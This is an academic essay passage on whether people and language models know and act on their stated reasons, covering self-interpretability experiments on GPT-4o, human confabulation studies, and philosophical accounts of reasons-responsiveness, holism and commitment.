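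The coders predicted what people said about themselves, not what they later did. In other research, answers to the same question predict smoking, self-employment and owning shares. Such answers generally predict real risk-taking better than choices between lotteries in a laboratory do. This isn't surprising if people base their answers on a lifetime of decisions, which they could do without having observed what caused any of them.

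### How far people and models can be compared

The closest parallel among language models is *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, could report how much weight they gave to different features when making choices. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. They gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

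The models learned to choose much as the characters would. Plunkett and colleagues then asked them, in a fresh context, how heavily they would weigh each feature when deciding for a character, and compared the answers with weights fitted to the models' own choices. The original models had never seen the characters' choices, and their reports had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini), so common sense about condos can't explain the results in the table.

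| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights they already used for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models came close to the human correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found. But they tested no people themselves, and the two experiments differ in important ways. The human figure averages each person's own correlation across nine features, while the model figure pools 500 weights from all 100 characters. About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve. The participants had also just made 100 choices they could think back on, whereas the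 models had no record of theirs. Unlike the models, the participants had not been trained on examples of correct reports.

How the models compare with people also depends on which human result is used. The trained models scored lower than the people who chose homes but higher than the people who chose films (0.57). The people who chose films did about as well as the models did before training on reports.

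The baselines also differ, because Morris and colleagues' observers had seen every choice made by the person they were judging, while the original versions of the models had seen none of the characters' choices. People's advantage over observers therefore can't be compared with the models' advantage over their original versions. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. In learning to make Macbeth's choices, a model may simply have learned to describe his tastes, without inspecting how it decides.

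None of these studies gave people and models the same test, and none of the human studies measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict new choices. They therefore provide no human figures to compare with the normalised simulatability gains of 11% to 36.5% for language models, or with the small advantage that a model's own explanations had over another model's. Morris and colleagues' method could provide such figures if observers saw some of a person's choices between homes and predicted the rest, with and without the person's reported weights. A model could make the same choices and report its own weights, and the same observers could predict its remaining choices.

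## What consistency shows about acting for reasons

When someone explains a choice one way today and another way next month, it is tempting to conclude that they had no real reason for it. The full argument has three steps:

1. The speaker gives different reasons for the same choice on different occasions.
2. The reasons the speaker gives therefore did not guide the choice.
3. The speaker therefore does not act for reasons.

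The first step is often true of both people and models, though rewording accounts for some of the variation.

Someone who gives different reasons for the same decision isn't necessarily giving false ones, because a person with several sufficient reasons can truthfully mention a different one each time. Inconsistency is stronger evidence of a false explanation when the speaker presents each reason as the only one. If a model gives ten incompatible accounts of what decided a case, at least nine are false, but one may be true. Even an explanation that a model writes after its answer may mention something that influenced the answer, such as an applicant's income stated in the prompt.

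The third step can fail even when the second is correct. A chess player might move her knight because the move wins a bishop, then tell a reporter that she wanted to control the centre. Her explanation is false, but she still moved the knight for a reason if she would have left it alone had another piece protected the bishop. Whether someone acts for reasons depends on how their choices would change if the reasons changed, and asking them twice for an explanation doesn't measure that.

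### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, defend an influential account of this ability, which they call reasons-responsiveness. The account is part of a theory of moral responsibility, so it may require more than acting for a reason does. In their view, people have the control over an act needed for moral responsibility only if the act comes from a process (a "mechanism") that is their own and responds to reasons.

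The first part of responding to reasons is recognising them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate this with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. To meet this requirement, the buyer must be someone who would recognise a good enough reason not to buy the ticket in some other situations, such as if it cost $5 million. These situations must also form an understandable pattern. A buyer who could see that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was, would not meet the requirement unless something explained the difference.

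The second part is acting on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation in which the person sees a good enough reason to act differently and does so for that reason. They hold that anyone who can react to one such reason can react to any other, a claim that many critics reject. One critic, Alfred Mele, imagined a man called Fred who is so afraid of leaving his house that he has stayed inside for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would have gone out if the house had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza accept that this makes Fred responsible for staying at home, though they wouldn't blame him for it. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) says he is open to a stricter standard.

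Researchers can test responsiveness by changing details of a case. If a model rejects a loan applicant who earns $40,000 and approves an otherwise identical one who earns $80,000, it appears to respond to income. If it then rejects a third such applicant who earns $90,000, it resembles the confused ticket buyer. Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function was a failure of responsiveness because its answer changed when the inputs were renamed, which was no reason to change it.

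Explanations still matter, because behaviour alone may not show whether someone failed to see a reason or saw it and couldn't act on it. Fred stays home from the wedding in either case, and the obvious way to find out why is to ask him. If his explanations are unreliable, it is harder to know what has gone wrong.

Responding well to most reasons may not be enough either. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours. He seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that he fails the test because his pattern of recognition makes no sense, they also have to excuse him when he slaps other people, whose pain he does recognise. One remedy is to require that a person can recognise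 the reason that actually applies. Researchers should therefore test whether a model recognises the particular reason in question, because it can score well on average and still miss that one.

### What counts as the same mechanism

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about mechanisms and not whole people. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. A demon, Jerry Garcia, will force him to continue if he shows any sign of stopping, but never has to intervene. If Jimi Hendrix asked Zappa to switch to the guitar, the demon would keep him playing the banjo, so Zappa can't respond to the request. But he is still playing for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore leave the demon out and ask how the process that actually produced the playing would have responded to Hendrix.

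This requires a way to tell when the same mechanism is operating. The philosopher Carl Ginet suggested avoiding the problem by asking about the agent "as he actually was". Fischer worries that we would then have to say which changes leave the agent as he actually was, which is much the same problem.

The problem arises for language models as well as people. When researchers resample a model, the parameters and the prompt stay the same, so it is natural to treat every run as the same mechanism. Researchers can then test whether the model responds to reasons by checking whether the rates of its answers change when the reasons do. Suppose a model approves a low-income applicant in 10% of runs and an otherwise identical high-income applicant in 90%. Two runs on the same application will disagree 18% of the time, but the model is clearly responding to income. A model that rejects both applicants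 every time is perfectly consistent but doesn't respond to income.

Someone could argue instead that the model uses one mechanism in a run where it works through an applicant's debts and another in a run where it follows a hint. This is somewhat plausible, since a person who calculates one day and guesses the next also seems to be doing two different things. But if every run counts as a new mechanism, resampling can't show how any one mechanism would have responded to other reasons.

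A persona makes a bigger difference. The same model may weigh an applicant's debts heavily when the prompt describes a cautious lender and ignore them when it describes a generous one. Fischer and Ravizza care about what actually produced the act, and the persona helped to produce it. A fair test of the cautious lender would therefore keep that persona and change only the applicant. Researchers should decide what to keep the same before they see the results. Otherwise they could explain away any inconsistency by claiming that different mechanisms produced the answers.

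### Reasons and the causes behind them

Sandis thinks that psychologists who study confabulation confuse the considerations people act on with other causes of what they do. Mad cow disease may be the reason a cow died, but it is not the cow's reason for dying. In his human example, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, and Frank's mistake comes from a bias he doesn't know he has. Sandis argues that Frank still knows his reason for hiring Arno. The bias explains why Frank believed Arno was faster, and Frank acted on that belief.

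Sandis suggests a test for such cases. If Frank would have hired Arno whatever he believed about their typing, the typing was not his reason. Sandis believes that everyday explanations usually pass this test. In a study he discusses, housewives tried the same detergent from three different boxes. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and praised the detergent in the box with the best-balanced colours. In his view, the packaging affects what people buy only by changing what they believe about the product.

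The detergent study doesn't test this, because it didn't check what the women would choose once they knew the detergents were the same. The experiments in which people favoured whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had are more relevant, and less favourable to Sandis. Given those results, it is easy to imagine Frank learning that Maureen types faster and deciding that typing doesn't matter much.

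Sandis also accepts that people sometimes give reasons when they had none. He says this of people who still call harmless incest wrong after giving up every argument for that verdict, and he thinks it may be true of people who explain choosing a face they didn't choose. Invented reasons can sound just like real ones, so Frank's explanation may be wrong even though it is sincere and plausible. Sandis's distinction blocks the general conclusion that people don't know their reasons, but it doesn't settle whether a particular person does.

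His view is also compatible with people changing their explanations over time. He claims only that people typically know what considerations they are acting on at the time, and allows that they may forget or misremember them later. An Irish voter could have known exactly why they were voting Yes and still given the wrong reason a year afterwards.

The distinction helps a model only if something in the model has the same role as Frank's belief about typing. If the model doesn't take anything to be a reason, its output still has causes, but the model didn't act on any consideration that its explanation could correctly describe.

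### When a reason applies in one case but not another

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds a view called holism, on which a consideration can favour an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Being funny is often a reason to make a remark, and a stronger one when the mood is too gloomy. But if the remark is also offensive, being funny may be no reason to make it.

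A prediction test can wrongly count this as incoherence. If a woman says she told a joke because it was funny, an observer may predict that she will tell another funny joke, even a cruel one. If she doesn't, the prediction fails, but she hasn't contradicted herself. The people who objected to risky activities but accepted boxing may likewise have thought the boxers' training and consent made a difference.

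People could use holism to excuse almost anything. Dana, who kept the extra change she was given when she bought a newspaper, could say that a seller's carelessness is a reason to keep the money only when she is the customer. Dancy's idea of a default helps because it requires an explanation only for exceptions. Pain, for example, is bad unless something explains why it isn't.

An explanation that is more than an excuse should name a real difference between the cases, and the speaker should treat that difference the same way elsewhere, even when doing so is inconvenient. If the woman also holds back a cruel joke that would win her an argument, cruelty is probably a genuine exception for her. The evidence is stronger if she mentioned the exception before she knew which jokes she would have the chance to tell.

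GPT-5.2's answers to the driving dilemma look bad by this standard, because the sex of the victims does not affect whether swerving is an active measure.

Some philosophers reject holism and say that the woman's whole reason was that the joke was funny, harmless and welcome. This disagreement makes little practical difference to testing explanations. On either view, "because it was funny" leaves out conditions that an observer needs to know, and a good test would include questions to the speaker about them.

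### Stating a reason as a commitment

A stated reason may also do more than report what happened. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that when people say what they believe or want, they take on the task of living up to it. She compares this to chess, where a player who sees her opponent make an illegal move assumes that one of them has made a mistake and needs correcting, rather than trying to work out what new rule the opponent is following. Similarly, people complain about hypocrisy instead of just adjusting their predictions about the hypocrite. In another paper, McGeer says that speakers have authority about their own minds because they help to make what they say true, not because they are especially accurate observers.

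If stating a reason is a commitment, a later inconsistency doesn't prove the speaker was wrong. As *Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021) points out, a person can often fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, whereas a tendency that doesn't show itself under suitable conditions may not exist. Suppose a manager says he hires for experience, then picks a novice. On McGeer's view, the important thing is how he responds when a colleague points this out. An ordinary retest can't reveal this, because researchers don't show people their earlier answers and ask them to explain the difference.

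The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has argued that even a poorly grounded explanation can benefit people by helping them see themselves as competent and coherent. If the manager tries to live up to his explanation, he may also become more consistent. But that can't change why he made an earlier choice. If he hired his last employee because she went to his old school, saying he hired her for her experience is still false, even if it improves his next decision.

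Memory helps people keep their commitments, but other things do too. The manager's colleagues may remember what he said and hold him to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, according to which plans and policies also help. Someone with a policy of working after dinner will turn down other plans for the evening, and this connects what they do on different days. They may also keep working out of habit after they have forgotten why they started.

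A model that starts each conversation afresh has the same parameters each time, whatever it said before. If it acts in a later conversation as it said it would, this is because it already tended to, not because it said so. A model that gives different reasons in two resamples therefore hasn't broken a commitment. Within one conversation, a user can hold a model to its earlier statements, and Gemma stuck to its first choice more often when that choice was visible to it.

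Developers could help a model keep a commitment by saving its statement and including it in later prompts, or by training the model to act on it. A reminder from a user is less dependable because the model can't check it without a record, and some models accept false reports of their choices even when the record is in their context. An organisation could also make the commitment itself. If a bank's model tells an applicant that a higher income would have changed its decision, the bank can promise to honour that statement when the applicant reapplies.

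### The parity argument

People forget their reasons, defend choices they never made and apply their principles selectively, yet hardly anyone concludes that people never act for reasons. If these failures don't show that about people, they can't by themselves show it about models. This parity argument is correct within its limited scope, because it needs only one kind of agent that fails the tests and still acts for reasons.

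Models may be less consistent than people in the reasons they state, but studies have rarely given both the same test. Anyone who concludes from such a difference that models don't act for reasons would also need to say how much inconsistency is too much, and Fischer and Ravizza's account sets no limit on how often someone's explanations may change.

A better objection is that people give plenty of other evidence that they act for reasons. They take an umbrella when rain is likely and leave it at home when it isn't, so a few bad explanations hardly count against them. Someone who doubts that models act for reasons can accept the parity argument and still ask for similar evidence about models. Experiments that change the facts in a prompt can provide some, but they also reveal cases like Gemma's mistake, in which something irrelevant changes the answer.

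A sceptic could also conclude that people who fail these tests weren't acting for reasons on those occasions either. Sandis comes close to this view when he says that people who can't defend their verdict on incest hold it for no reason. Treating people and models alike in such cases would then mean denying that either acted for reasons.

The parity argument therefore doesn't establish that models act for reasons or that their explanations are accurate. Even perfect scores would not settle the first question. A thermostat turns on the heating in an understandable pattern, but it doesn't recognise the cold as a reason. Fischer and Ravizza's account excludes thermostats by requiring recognition, but it is hard to see how anyone could test a model for recognition except through what it does and says.

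Moral responsibility would require still more. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make the mechanism that produces their actions their own partly by coming to see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or blame them. A model can write that it sees itself this way, but it could have learned to write this from human text whether or not it was true.
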